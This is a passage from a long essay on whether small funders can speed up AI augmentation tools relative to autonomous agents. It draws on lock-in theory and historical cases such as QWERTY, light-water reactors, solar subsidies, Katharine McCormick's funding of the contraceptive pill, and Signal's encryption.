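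If the timing of one technology can change, the order in which it and other developments arrive often can too. Suppose that governments were going to set up a way to share the income from automation in 2034, and that full automation was going to arrive in 2036. A company that brings automation forward by three years reverses the order, even though both still happen. Barnett has reason to care about this order. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years at roughly one in three. Barnett expects people in such a world to live mostly on welfare, investments, charity and family support, so it would matter a lot whether those arrangements were ready when wages fell.

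This reply has an important limit, because technologies that depend on the same scarce ingredient tend to advance together. Augmentation tools and agents usually run on the same models, so a better model speeds up both. A niche builder can change which comes first mainly by working on the parts the two don't share, such as specialised data, the interface, or tests of how well a person and an AI system work together.

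Some people who accept much of the founders' determinism still reject their conclusion. *Human agency at stake*, by the LessWrong user senyakk, concedes that automation is inevitable but holds that people can still decide where to deploy it, how fast and for whose benefit. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, argues that the way a society produces things largely shapes the society, and gives the example of rice, which needs shared irrigation and so more collective organisation than wheat. But it adds, by analogy, that a lot of water never reaches the valley floor. Some stays in mountain lakes and glaciers, and some ice has remained frozen for over a million years.

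The author also compares how countries left the British Empire. The empire was bound to end, but Canada and Australia withdrew slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Faster automation gives society less time to prepare, and the author thinks the founders should openly defend that consequence instead of presenting themselves as powerless. The author isn't calling for automation to stop, and expects that delaying self-driving cars, for instance, would lead to deaths.

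Barnett seems to accept that it matters how AI systems gain power. He told Kulveit that it would be bad if they seized it by force, but probably good or at least neutral if people gave it to them gradually through law and trade. He hopes his work helps bring about the peaceful version. But if a startup can affect which of these happens, the future isn't completely fixed.

Before they published the essay, the founders made a different objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and it is harder to answer. Besiroglu borrowed a question from the economist Robin Hanson, asking what someone in the 1500s could have done, with only the knowledge of the time, that would predictably make today's world better. He thinks our position is even worse, because far more will change before technology stops advancing. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested the British campaign against slavery as a counterexample. Erdil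 replied that slavery ended mainly because the Industrial Revolution had made it inefficient.

One objection doesn't depend on determinism. Small actions might have enormous effects on the distant future, but nobody would know which ones to take. This applies much less to someone who wants a particular tool to exist two years earlier than it otherwise would. Funders who take the objection seriously should aim for effects within a few years, when they can still check whether they were right.

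### When someone else would have done it

Even if the Mechanize essay is wrong and the future of AI is not fixed, a grant can make no difference if somebody else would soon have done the same work. This is the problem of replaceability, and for small actors it is a bigger worry than determinism.

Forethought describes several ways that outside funding can fail to change the path of AI. Firms may already have taken the best opportunities, leaving little to speed up. They may also respond to a grant by doing less themselves. If a foundation pays for ten engineers and companies then move six of theirs to other projects, the problem gains only four engineers. When the grant ends, the companies may move their engineers back, returning the technology to its earlier path.

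Automation could also reduce the value of building tools early. If AI makes programming much easier, a tool that takes a team a year to build today might later take one person an afternoon, so building it now would save everyone else only an afternoon. Worse, the tool may be obsolete by the time it's ready, because new models don't work with it or make it unnecessary. Deep learning made earlier generations of translation software obsolete.

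Forethought doesn't think these problems make acceleration hopeless. The market might take a year or two to react, which can be long enough if the timing is right. Funders can also choose work that companies have little reason to do, or that AI will be slow to automate, such as work that requires human participants or biological experiments. They can aim for the near future, because it's easier to predict. They can also pay for things that will stay useful when models change. A carefully assembled dataset will probably outlast software written to get around one model's weaknesses.

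A funder can even try to have its spending dwarfed by that of companies. If a demonstration shows companies that people want a certain kind of tool, and they rush to build it, they take over the funder's work, though they may not share its aims.

The advice to choose work that companies neglect involves a trade-off. Companies often neglect a product because customers won't pay much for it. That gives the funder a long head start, but it also means nobody may be willing to maintain the product when the grant runs out.

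### Three months or twenty-four

Suppose a foundation spends $1.2 million on a tool for food safety inspectors. The tool reads a factory's records and suggests what to check, and the inspector decides. At release, 400 inspectors start using it. A company already sells an agent that chooses what to check and writes the inspection report by itself. In month 12, the inspectors' agency will sign a five-year contract for one kind of software.

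The value of the grant depends heavily on when a company would have sold an equally good augmentation tool to the same inspectors.

| | Company catches up after 3 months | Company catches up after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra use due to the grant | 1,200 inspector-months | 9,600 inspector-months |
| Cost per extra inspector-month | $1,000 | $125 |
| Options in month 12 without the grant | The agent or an augmentation tool | Only the agent |

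If the company catches up after three months, the agency can choose an augmentation tool in month 12 whether or not the foundation made its grant. The grant has bought three months of early use and probably hasn't affected the contract.

If the company needs 24 months, the extra use is eight times as large, but the contract makes a bigger difference. The grant lets the agency choose a tool that its inspectors have used for a year, when it would otherwise have to buy the agent or put off its decision. If it chooses the tool, the inspectors keep making the decisions until month 72, four years after the company would have caught up. The temporary lead has this lasting effect because it covers the month when the agency chooses.

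Now suppose a general-purpose model released in month 9 can do everything the tool does when an inspector simply asks it. The 24-month lead shrinks to nine. The grant buys 3,600 extra inspector-months at about $333 each, and the agency has an alternative to the agent in month 12 anyway. So the foundation has to guess how fast models will improve as well as what its competitors will do.

### The founders since the essay

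Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they differed mainly on whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed supply of computing power and data. His median date for full automation is 2040.

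That date is consistent with the essay, which set no deadline. But it leaves about 13 years in which people would still do some of the work, and a two-year head start for a good augmentation tool would be a sizeable part of that time. According to Patel, the two also agreed that civilisation needs a sensible plan, and that the US should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. Erdil thinks it's too early to pause AI development, which suggests he thinks people could pause it. A plan or a treaty would seem to be of little use if humanity will develop the same technologies in the same way whatever it chooses.

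Mechanize was itself a small firm trying to change the pace of AI. It announced $9.1 million in funding earlier in 2026. In August, Google was reportedly in talks to pay around $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the hiring deal by 12 September and that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August.

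If the reported figure is roughly right, Google didn't think it could quickly replace what Mechanize had. But SiliconANGLE notes that people generally considered Google's coding agents worse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Google wanted the technology to improve them. Mechanize may therefore have given Google better coding agents months or more sooner, while having much less effect on when the world got them.

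## Nuclear reactors and solar panels: when an early push decides which technology wins

A small early lead usually disappears as rivals catch up, but it can last and grow if each person who adopts a technology makes it more attractive to the next person. If agents and augmentation tools compete this way, a small funder who acts early could have an unusually large effect for its budget.

### Ten factories and two machines

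The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It covers technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. In the model, chance events can lead an economy into lock-in, where switching to a rival has become too costly even if the rival is better. Ordinary taxes and subsidies then do little to reverse the lock-in.

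For example, ten factories each need a machine, which can be type A or type B. Five prefer A and five prefer B. When nobody owns either type, a factory values its favourite at 10 and the other at 8. Each machine sold then adds 1 to the value of that type for every later buyer, perhaps because spare parts and trained mechanics become easier to find. The factories buy one at a time, and each chooses the type it values more at that moment, or its favourite if the two are equal.

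Suppose three factories that prefer A happen to buy first. The next factory prefers B, which is worth 10 to it, but A is now worth 8 + 3 = 11. It buys A, which makes A still more attractive, so all the later factories buy A too.

| Order in which the factories buy | Sales after three purchases | Final sales |
|---|---|---|
| Those that prefer A go first | A 3, B 0 | A 10, B 0 |
| Those that prefer B go first | A 0, B 3 | A 0, B 10 |
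| The two kinds alternate, starting with A | A 2, B 1 | A 5, B 5 |

The factories and their tastes are the same in every row, and only the order differs.

In a large market, neat alternation wouldn't last. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) treats each new buyer as equally likely to be either kind, so the lead rises and falls until one machine is far enough ahead that everyone buys it. In the example, a lead of three is enough. When sales are level, A has a 50% chance of winning, and each machine of lead adds about 17 percentage points. A funder who buys one A machine before anyone else raises A's chance to 67%, and buying two raises it to 83%.

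Acting late costs far more. Once B has sold ten more machines than A, even a factory that prefers A would need a discount of 8 to buy it, and the discount needed grows with every further sale of B.

Some technologies don't work like this. As Arthur points out, hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the best dam sites are taken, so an early lead tends to shrink.

### A naval reactor on land

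The nuclear reactor is the usual example of industrial-scale lock-in. Most power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to carry away heat and slow neutrons. Other designs use heavy water, or graphite with a gas. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, where a compact reactor mattered more than cheap electricity.

In the 1950s the US government wanted a civilian nuclear power station quickly. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* describes how Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team adapted a design for an aircraft carrier reactor to build the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The plant was running less than four years after construction began. Milton Shaw, who led that work, took charge of the government's reactor development division in 1964.

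Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes a 1990 study in which the economist Robin Cowan argued that demonstrating peaceful nuclear power during the Cold War had taken priority over finding the most efficient reactor design. Engineers then gained most of their experience with light-water reactors, which made that design the sensible choice for the next power station. Cowan thought there were good scientific and engineering reasons to believe that other designs might have been better if they had been developed as much.

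Light water had workable alternatives, since Britain built gas-cooled reactors and Canada built heavy-water ones. But France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water around the end of the 1960s. American experience may have put light water ahead, as Cowan's account suggests, or light water may simply have been cheaper to build. There is no fair comparison to settle the question, because nobody developed the alternatives as much as light water.

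The case is also a poor model for a foundation in one respect, because a government paid for the early push and wanted submarines. A small actor could still imitate the readiness of Rickover's team, which had a design it could adapt when a large buyer was in a hurry.

### The argument about keyboards

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with bad choices. Their main target is the story of the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won largely because typing schools taught touch typing on it first, and that it then kept out a better layout patented by August Dvorak in 1936. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's layout is better.

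Much of the case for the Dvorak keyboard came from a US Navy experiment in 1944. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose by 75%. Another 18 typists practised on QWERTY and gained only 28%. *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) explains why the comparison was unfair. The experimenters used the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group but averaged the first four and last four for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four scores alone cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. By one account, Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, ran the experiment.

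Later estimates of Dvorak's advantage are much smaller. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put it at 2–6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Puffert accepts that neither figure would justify retraining everyone.

QWERTY's origins also look less accidental now. Early typewriters jammed when a typist struck two neighbouring typebars in quick succession. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* contains 146 such letter pairs with the QWERTY layout, compared with 2,358 with Dvorak's. QWERTY was therefore close to the best design for that machine, but people still use it on modern keyboards, which have no typebars. Arthur thought this was the most common kind of lock-in, in which people make a sensible choice and cannot easily undo it when conditions change.

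Liebowitz and Margolis also criticise the theory in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten buyers, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Buyers who consider only the present all choose A, although B would be worth more once over 30 people used it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that whoever owned B could make money by selling it cheaply at first and charging more later.

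On Arthur's numbers, the discounts would be small. The owner would have to cover a shortfall of 6 for each of the first ten buyers and 3 for each of the next ten, or 90 altogether. For 100 buyers, B would be worth a total of 1,750, compared with 1,450 for A.

This is a good reply when B has an owner who can foresee its value and afford to wait, but Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology. Nobody could recover the discounts on an openly published method, for instance, but a philanthropist could pay the 90 without needing it back. That may be the best theoretical reason to think a small early grant could matter.

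Laboratory tests haven't settled whether people get stuck with a worse technology. HKUST (2010) reports an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which 80 people, in groups of four, repeatedly chose between two platforms. The worse platform often had a monopoly for the first third of the game, but no group ever got stuck on it. Heggedal and Helland reproduced this result in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012), but it disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs for outcomes in which a player would still want to switch. Four people in a laboratory can also coordinate much more easily than millions of typists.

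### What would settle it

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can last, but they doubt that people keep a worse technology when they know of a better one and could profitably switch. To prove them wrong, someone would need evidence that a rival technology was better, that people could have known this at the time, and that switching would have repaid its full cost.

Britain's small coal wagons come close. Puffert cites estimates that larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%, but the small ones survived until the government nationalised the railways and coal mines after the Second World War. Mining companies owned many of the wagons, and the law required railways to carry them or pay compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced most of the small wagons. Liebowitz and Margolis could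 still ask what it would have cost to change the law sooner.

It is easier to show that history matters at all. Railway gauges suggest that places with similar needs can end up with different technology because they started with different technology. George Stephenson used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from a mining tramway, and over half the world's railways now use it. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway wanted 5 feet 6 inches. Australia still has three regional gauges. Many engineers would now prefer a wider gauge than Stephenson's, but not enough to pay for converting existing track.

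A small funder can work with this weaker claim. Someone who wants AI to leave decisions with people needs the effect of an early push to last, whether or not economists would call the alternative a market failure. The criticism of the QWERTY story is still a useful warning, because a head start is unlikely to save a tool that users find much worse.

### Who paid for cheap solar power

Solar panels are a closer parallel because people deliberately promoted them. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for two decades panels made sense mainly where nobody could run a cable. Satellites were the first important market, followed by navigation buoys, offshore platforms and pocket calculators.

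In 1976 solar panels cost about $106 a watt in 2019 dollars, and the world had installed roughly 0.3 megawatts. By 2019 the price was about $0.38 a watt, and total installed capacity was around 580 gigawatts. Capacity had doubled about 21 times, and the price had fallen by an average of a little over 20% with each doubling. Engineers call this pattern a learning curve, although research and cheaper materials also helped lower the price.

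Doubling total installed solar capacity in 1976 would have taken only about $32 million worth of panels. In 2012, with about 100 gigawatts installed and panels at roughly $1 a watt, it would have taken about $100 billion. An early buyer could therefore lower the price for far less money. But the 1976 purchase would still have left panels at more than $80 a watt, far too expensive for the grid, so it would have been worthwhile only if others went on to buy vastly more.

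Government support drove down the price of solar panels. Japan began a large programme of rooftop subsidies in 1994. In 2000, a German law guaranteed owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price of electricity. German customers paid for this through their electricity bills, and the commitments eventually came to more than €100 billion. Chinese manufacturers, with state support, built the huge factories that brought prices down further.

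Smaller actors helped design the subsidies. In 1993 the Bavarian town of Hammelburg began paying panel owners enough for their electricity to cover their costs. Aachen adopted a similar scheme after a campaign by a local solar association. Hans-Josef Fell, a councillor behind the Hammelburg scheme, later helped write the national law as a member of parliament.

The towns spent very little compared with the national bill. It is hard to judge how much difference they made, because Germany already required utilities to buy renewable electricity and Japan had its own programme. Solar power would probably have become cheap without Hammelburg, but perhaps some years later. The technology kept developing in the direction its supporters wanted, even though Chinese competition bankrupted many German manufacturers.

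### What could lock in, and what is easy to change

In Arthur's model, an early lead matters only for benefits that a technology gains from its own users. If every machine sold in the ten-factory example had raised the value of both types equally, each factory would have kept buying its favourite. Agents and augmentation tools share models and data centres, so better models and more data centres don't by themselves lock in agents.

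The model underneath a product is often easy to replace. A builder may be able to switch a tool to a rival's model within days, although retesting the tool takes longer. Menus and screen layouts are easy to copy. Links to a company's other software are harder to replace, but AI that writes code should make replacing them easier.

Training methods could be more persistent. A lab that rewards agents for finishing tasks accumulates simulated workplaces, automatic graders and staff who know how to use them. To train a model to improve a person's decisions, the lab would need people, or convincing simulations of them, and a way to score their decisions. Each investment in agent training therefore lowers the cost of building the next agent more than the cost of building the next augmentation tool. Forethought suggests promoting a safer paradigm by building impressive systems within it and developing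 measures that support it, such as tests of honesty.

Data can widen an early lead. Agents record which actions complete a task, while augmentation tools record which suggestions people accept, change or reject. A product with more users collects more of the data that improves products of its kind. A funder could partly offset this by paying for a public dataset of people working with AI, if the people in it agreed.

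Office routines are probably the hardest to reverse. If an insurer gave its claims to an agent and dismissed its 40 assessors, then two years later the assessors would have other jobs, nobody would have trained new ones, and managers would have rewritten their procedures around the agent. To benefit from a tool that made assessors twice as good, the insurer would have to rebuild a whole department, much as the railways had to replace most of their wagons. Routines can also protect augmentation, for example if regulators require an assessor to explain and sign each decision.

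The wealthy owners of AI agents can sell them at a loss for years. A niche builder with a better tool may not be able to raise enough money to do the same, even if the tool would eventually earn it back. Drago worries that once enough people have lost their jobs, augmentation could become too expensive compared with the alternatives, as nuclear power did.

### One year, three years or thirteen

The time left for an early push depends on how quickly agents improve, and forecasts vary widely. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts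 in every field by 2030. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

If a project starts now, takes a year to build a tool and needs another six months to get it into offices, the tool would arrive in mid-2028. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI may already outperform the experts the tool was meant to help by then. On Patel's forecast, the tool would have about a year and a half before that happens, and on Erdil's, more than 11 years.

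The window may close later or earlier than any of these dates. Offices may keep people in charge long after an agent could do the work, because of laws, habits or customers' wishes. But a large employer could sign a five-year contract for agents next spring and reorganise its staff around them before AI matches its best people.

Solar panels took about four decades after 1976 to compete widely with fossil fuels, longer than even Erdil's median forecast. Shippingport took less than four years because its engineers started with an existing design. Funders who believe the shorter forecasts should probably also start with what exists, by helping offices adopt augmentation tools that already work before those offices sign long contracts for agents. A new training method may take several years to test and spread, so funding one makes more sense for those who agree with Erdil.

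## The contraceptive pill: one donor pays for research that firms avoided

The contraceptive pill cost far less to develop than cheap solar power, and Katharine McCormick paid for most of the research that led to it. She had a biology degree from MIT and a fortune from her husband's family, which had founded the farm machinery company International Harvester. In the 1950s she paid a small laboratory in Massachusetts to find out whether hormones could prevent pregnancy, a question that drug companies and governments preferred to avoid.

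### From a small grant to a $40,000 cheque

McCormick met Margaret Sanger, who led the American birth control movement, in 1917. According to Ms. Magazine's *The Forgotten Mother of the Contraceptive Pill* (2025), she posed as a buyer of medical supplies in Europe and smuggled hundreds of diaphragms home in the linings of her clothes for Sanger's clinics. She gained full control of her husband's money when he died in 1947. Three years later she wrote to Sanger to ask which research on contraception most needed funding.

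Sanger had wanted a contraceptive pill since 1912, and early in 1951 she met Gregory Pincus, a biologist who might be able to make one. Harvard had refused him tenure, and he had co-founded a private laboratory near Worcester, Massachusetts. The hormone progesterone stops a woman's ovaries from releasing more eggs during pregnancy, and Pincus thought it would do the same in a woman who wasn't pregnant.

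PBS's *A Timeline of Contraception* gives the most detailed account of the funding. Planned Parenthood made a small grant in April 1951, and within a year Pincus had confirmed that progesterone stopped rabbits and rats from ovulating. In October he asked the Chicago drug company G. D. Searle for more money. Its research director refused and called Pincus's earlier work for the company "a lamentable failure". In January 1952 Planned Parenthood decided the project was too risky and stopped paying for it.

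The work stagnated for 17 months. On 8 June 1953 Sanger took McCormick to see the laboratory, and McCormick wrote a cheque for $40,000. American Heritage's *The Story Of The Pill* dates their first meeting with Pincus to early 1951, but says that none of the three left a written record of it. The 1953 date better fits a project that had run out of money.

McCormick then gave $150,000–180,000 a year and more than $2 million in all (about $20 million in today's money), according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spawning Birth Control*. At that annual rate, she would have given roughly $1.1–1.3 million by the time the pill won approval in 1960. Sanger at first wanted her to spread the money across several universities, but McCormick had little faith in academic research and, according to PBS, wanted to see a pill in her lifetime.

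### A drug that already existed

Natural progesterone was impractical as a pill because a woman had to swallow 300–400 milligrams a day. Pincus asked about a dozen companies for synthetic versions, and they sent him 15. The best two came from Searle and Syntex, a small company in Mexico City. Women needed only 20 milligrams a day of Searle's hormone or 40 of Syntex's. In Massachusetts, the gynaecologist John Rock tested the method on 50 women, none of whom ovulated during treatment. State law made a larger trial there impossible, so he and Pincus began one in Puerto Rico in April 1956.

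Searle supplied its hormone but would not pay for the research directly. The ABA Journal article *May 9, 1960* reports that the company worried about liability and sent the drug in unmarked containers. But Searle later manufactured the pill, sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 20 volumes of clinical data, and had a sales force ready to market it.

Junod and Marks (2002), in *Women's Trials*, trace the approval through the FDA's own records. The agency approved Searle's pill, Enovid, on 10 June 1957 for menstrual disorders and infertility. It gave final approval for contraception on 23 June 1960. (Many accounts give a date in May, when the approval was still conditional on changes to the label.)

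Searle owned the patent. In 1964 alone it made $24 million in net profit from the pill, about 12 times what McCormick gave altogether.

### Why companies and governments stayed away

PBS's *G.D. Searle Develops the Pill* explains the companies' reluctance. Thirty states still had laws restricting the advertising and sale of birth control. Catholics made up a quarter of the population, and Searle could have lost employees and hospital customers as well as buyers in a boycott. Its executives also doubted that healthy women would take a drug every day just to avoid pregnancy.

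Governments were also reluctant to support the research. In 1955 the British Ministry of Health said it wanted no part in testing contraceptives, and the following year Britain's Medical Research Council refused to sponsor any monitoring of the new drug. President Eisenhower said in 1959 that birth control was "not our business". In Columbia University's oral history *Mary Lasker*, the health campaigner said the US National Institutes of Health spent about $6 million a year on fertility control, out of $880 million. She blamed fear of Catholic members of Congress, who could vote against the institutes' budget.

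### How many years she gained

The hormones would have existed without McCormick. In an interview for Web of Stories, the chemist Carl Djerassi said his team at Syntex completed its hormone on 15 October 1951, 20 months before her first cheque. Schering developed a closely related hormone in Germany the same year, according to *The clinical relevance of progestogens in hormonal contraception*, and Searle's own chemist made Enovid's main ingredient soon afterwards. But Syntex had no interest in testing its hormone as a contraceptive.

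Other companies did become interested. *Tamoxifen from Failed Contraceptive Pill to Best-Selling Breast Cancer Medicine* describes how the British firm ICI surveyed the field in 1956 to decide whether to enter it. When Searle told shareholders about its new drug, TIME's *Medicine* reported that dozens of laboratories were looking for a contraceptive pill. But Pincus had announced his results at a conference in Tokyo in October 1955, so some of these rivals may have been reacting to research that McCormick had paid for.

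The drug company Parke-Davis sold Syntex's hormone for menstrual disorders and had a licence to sell it as a contraceptive too. Djerassi told Web of Stories that the company gave up the contraceptive licence because it feared a Catholic boycott. Syntex had to find another partner, and its pill came out in 1962, two years after Searle's. By 1965 seven companies, including Parke-Davis, had won approval for their pills.

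McCormick may have brought the pill forward by more than the two years that separated it from the second one, because the second company could see that the first had found customers. A better estimate starts with Enovid's approval for menstrual disorders, which might well have happened without her. By late 1959 half a million American women were taking it, many of them presumably as a contraceptive. Suppose Searle had noticed this at the start of 1959 and only then begun contraceptive trials. The real trials took three and a half years from their start in Puerto Rico to the application, and approval took another eight months. On that schedule the pill would have arrived in 1963, three years later than it did.

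The pill could easily have taken longer. In 1961 and 1962 the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects, and governments tightened their drug laws. Junod and Marks argue that Enovid was approved during a brief window and that regulators would have treated a later application much more cautiously. If companies had also waited until 1963 to start, and then needed the seven years that passed between McCormick's first cheque and approval, the pill would have been approved in 1970.

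Katharine McCormick's funding probably made the pill available three to ten years earlier. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because Searle would have found it hard to ignore half a million customers. Even three years is a lot for a little over $1 million, since 2.3 million American women were on the pill by 1963.

McCormick and Sanger wanted a contraceptive that women controlled, and they got one, although it required a doctor's prescription. *The new contraceptive revolution* reports that large drug firms have since abandoned much of their contraceptive research.

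### The women who tested it

Rock and Pincus presented their first trial in Massachusetts as a fertility study. The Puerto Rican trial began with 221 women, according to EBSCO's *Birth Control Pills Are Tested in Puerto Rico*, and people still argue about what the women knew. *A review of recommendations, efficacy, and patient safety for over-the-counter norgestrel* states that the research relied on a lack of informed consent. American Heritage, which interviewed members of Pincus's team, reports that each volunteer heard about the side effects and a remote risk of permanent harm or death, though the team had an obvious interest in remembering it that way. Until 1962, American law didn't require researchers to tell patients that a drug was experimental.

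Even an honest warning would have been incomplete. One of Pincus's assistants recalled that the team didn't know whether women who stopped taking the pill would then have children of only one sex. Many of the volunteers were poor and frightened of another pregnancy, which made it harder for them to refuse.

In December 1956 the trial's medical director told Pincus and Rock that the pill prevented pregnancy completely but caused too many side effects to be generally acceptable. They kept the 10-milligram dose. At least 20% of the women in Puerto Rico quit because of side effects, as did 66% in a trial in Los Angeles. Researchers later found that 2.5 milligrams worked.

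The most serious danger was blood clots. British researchers estimated in the late 1960s that about 1 in 2,000 women on the pill had a clot each year that needed hospital treatment. Searle's application covered 897 women, only 132 of whom had taken the pill continuously for a year or more. At the British rate, a group that size would have less than one case a year, so the trial would probably have missed the clots even if its organisers had treated the women better. Junod and Marks defend the approval as careful by the standards of the time.

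Someone with less at stake, however, might have reduced the dose sooner. Regulators suspected Pincus's team of treating side effects as a nuisance, and they gave considerable weight to Edward Tyler, a Los Angeles doctor with no stake in any particular pill. In Britain, a voluntary body called the Family Planning Association ran its own trials to find the lowest dose that worked before letting its clinics use the drug. Britain's first contraceptive pill was half as strong as America's.

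McCormick was in a hurry and complained that the FDA was "slow as molasses" over the 1957 application, which it approved within the 60 days the law allowed. She had no board to persuade, so she could rescue a project that Planned Parenthood considered too risky, but also had little reason to slow the research down. For a fraction of what she spent, she could have paid a doctor like Tyler to test the pill independently and report the side effects directly to her.

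### Wheat in Mexico

The Rockefeller Foundation took a slower approach to agricultural research. In 1943 it started a programme with the Mexican government and hired its own scientists. One of them, Norman Borlaug, bred wheat that resisted stem rust, a fungal disease. He grew two generations a year by moving seed between regions with different growing seasons. By 1956 Mexico was growing enough wheat to feed itself, and the programme later became an international research centre that still breeds wheat and maize.

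Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, cites both this work and the pill as inspirations. It repeats an estimate that the Green Revolution, the wider spread of high-yielding crops, saved a billion people from starvation. Governments, companies and the Ford Foundation share the credit, and nobody knows how soon other breeders would have produced similar wheat. Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories* makes the more limited claim that foundations are reasonably credited with the research behind the Green Revolution.

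FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, recommends that the OpenAI Foundation imitate Warren Weaver, who ran Rockefeller's natural sciences division. Weaver put about 80% of the division's budget into molecular biology for about two decades and also backed the early crop research. By 1965, 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology had gone to people the foundation had funded. But a foundation that funds much of a small field will naturally have funded many of its prizewinners, so the count doesn't show how much sooner their discoveries came because of the funding.

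Weaver and McCormick both concentrated their money. McCormick could stop funding once Searle was selling the pill, but wheat breeders have to keep working because rust evolves and attacks varieties that used to resist it. AI tools similarly need maintenance every time the models they run on change, so a single grant may not be enough.

### Which of her advantages an AI funder would have

McCormick's money achieved a lot because Pincus had a clear goal, companies had neglected the field, the decisive step was cheap, and a manufacturer was available. AI augmentation tools have some of these advantages.

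Pincus knew what would count as success, because a woman on the pill either ovulated or didn't. Ovulation wasn't always easy to measure, and tests on some women who took natural progesterone gave contradictory results, but the larger trials could count pregnancies instead. It is much harder to tell whether an AI tool helps people think better. A funder can make success easier to measure by choosing a narrow job, such as finding safety violations in factories, and comparing how many an inspector finds with and without the tool.

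Frontier labs already sell general-purpose augmentation tools such as assistants, and many startups build on the labs' models, so a similar tool funded by a donor would probably be built anyway. The pill was unusual because companies ignored it for years and then found it extremely profitable. The closest match in AI may be a design that companies wrongly expect users to dislike. For example, a tool might prompt a doctor to enter her own diagnosis before it offers one. If a trial showed that doctors kept using it and made fewer mistakes, companies would have a reason to sell it.

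The decisive step can be cheap for AI too. Pincus got his hormones free, and a niche builder can rent a model that may have cost more than $100 million to train. But McCormick's funding, $20 million in today's money, is at least five times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside for its self-enhancement round this year. Pincus's team could also influence what went into the pill. Some batches turned out to contain traces of oestrogen, another hormone, and others none, so the team had Searle add a set amount to every tablet, according to American Heritage. A niche builder usually can't stop a lab from changing its model during a long study, and the results may not hold for the new version. But the builder can switch to a rival lab's model, as Pincus could have turned to Syntex if Searle had stopped supplying him.

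Frontier labs could bring a tool to users much faster than Searle brought the pill to pharmacies. But Searle had no reason to change what the pill did, because women bought it for the same effect that McCormick wanted. A lab that takes over an augmentation tool can remove the step where the user decides, and many customers might prefer the tool without it. A funder who owned rights to the tool could license it on the condition that the step stayed. Pincus could probably have obtained a share of the pill's patent for his laboratory, but he never tried.

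## Signal and One Laptop per Child: two prototypes meant to set an example

A small group that doesn't own a patent can still try to change what large firms build by showing them a working example. The funders' theory of change is that the builder makes something that works, a large firm copies it, the copy keeps the feature the builder cares about, and that feature does people some good.

Signal's few programmers got WhatsApp to encrypt the messages of a billion people. One Laptop per Child, a much more famous project, helped make cheap laptops popular but did little for the children it was meant to teach.

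### How the encryption works

A messaging company can normally read whatever passes through its servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this by scrambling each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The Signal protocol is a set of rules for encrypting messages this way even when the recipient's phone is switched off.

Each phone creates pairs of keys, which are very long numbers. It keeps one key of each pair secret and puts the other, the public key, on the company's server. When Anna writes to Ben, her phone fetches his public keys and combines them with her secret ones to compute a shared secret. Ben's phone later does a matching calculation and gets the same result. The server can't compute the shared secret because it has only the public keys.

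The phones use the shared secret to make a new key for every message and then delete the old ones. A thief who copies the keys from Ben's phone today can't use them to unlock messages intercepted last week. The phones also keep mixing in fresh secrets, which can shut the thief out of later messages. *Standardising by running code* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2019) reports that the protocol was first called Axolotl, after a salamander that heals itself.

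A dishonest server could still give Anna a false key for Ben, so WhatsApp lets them compare a 60-digit code, which won't match if someone has swapped the keys.

### From a few programmers to a billion users

The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike co-founded a startup that made an encrypted texting app called TextSecure. Twitter bought the startup in 2011 and published the app's code. Marlinspike later left Twitter and founded Open Whisper Systems in 2013 to keep developing the app.

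Most of the known funding came from the Open Technology Fund, which distributes US government money and gave the project about $3 million between 2013 and 2016. The Knight Foundation awarded the project $416,000 in 2014 to expand TextSecure and bring it to iPhones (MediaShift, 2014). The Shuttleworth Foundation also gave a grant. Marlinspike, writing as moxie0 (2018), recalled in *Signal Foundation* that the project had averaged 2.3 full-time software developers and never had more than seven people. It took no venture capital because the team thought investors would want to put profit before users.

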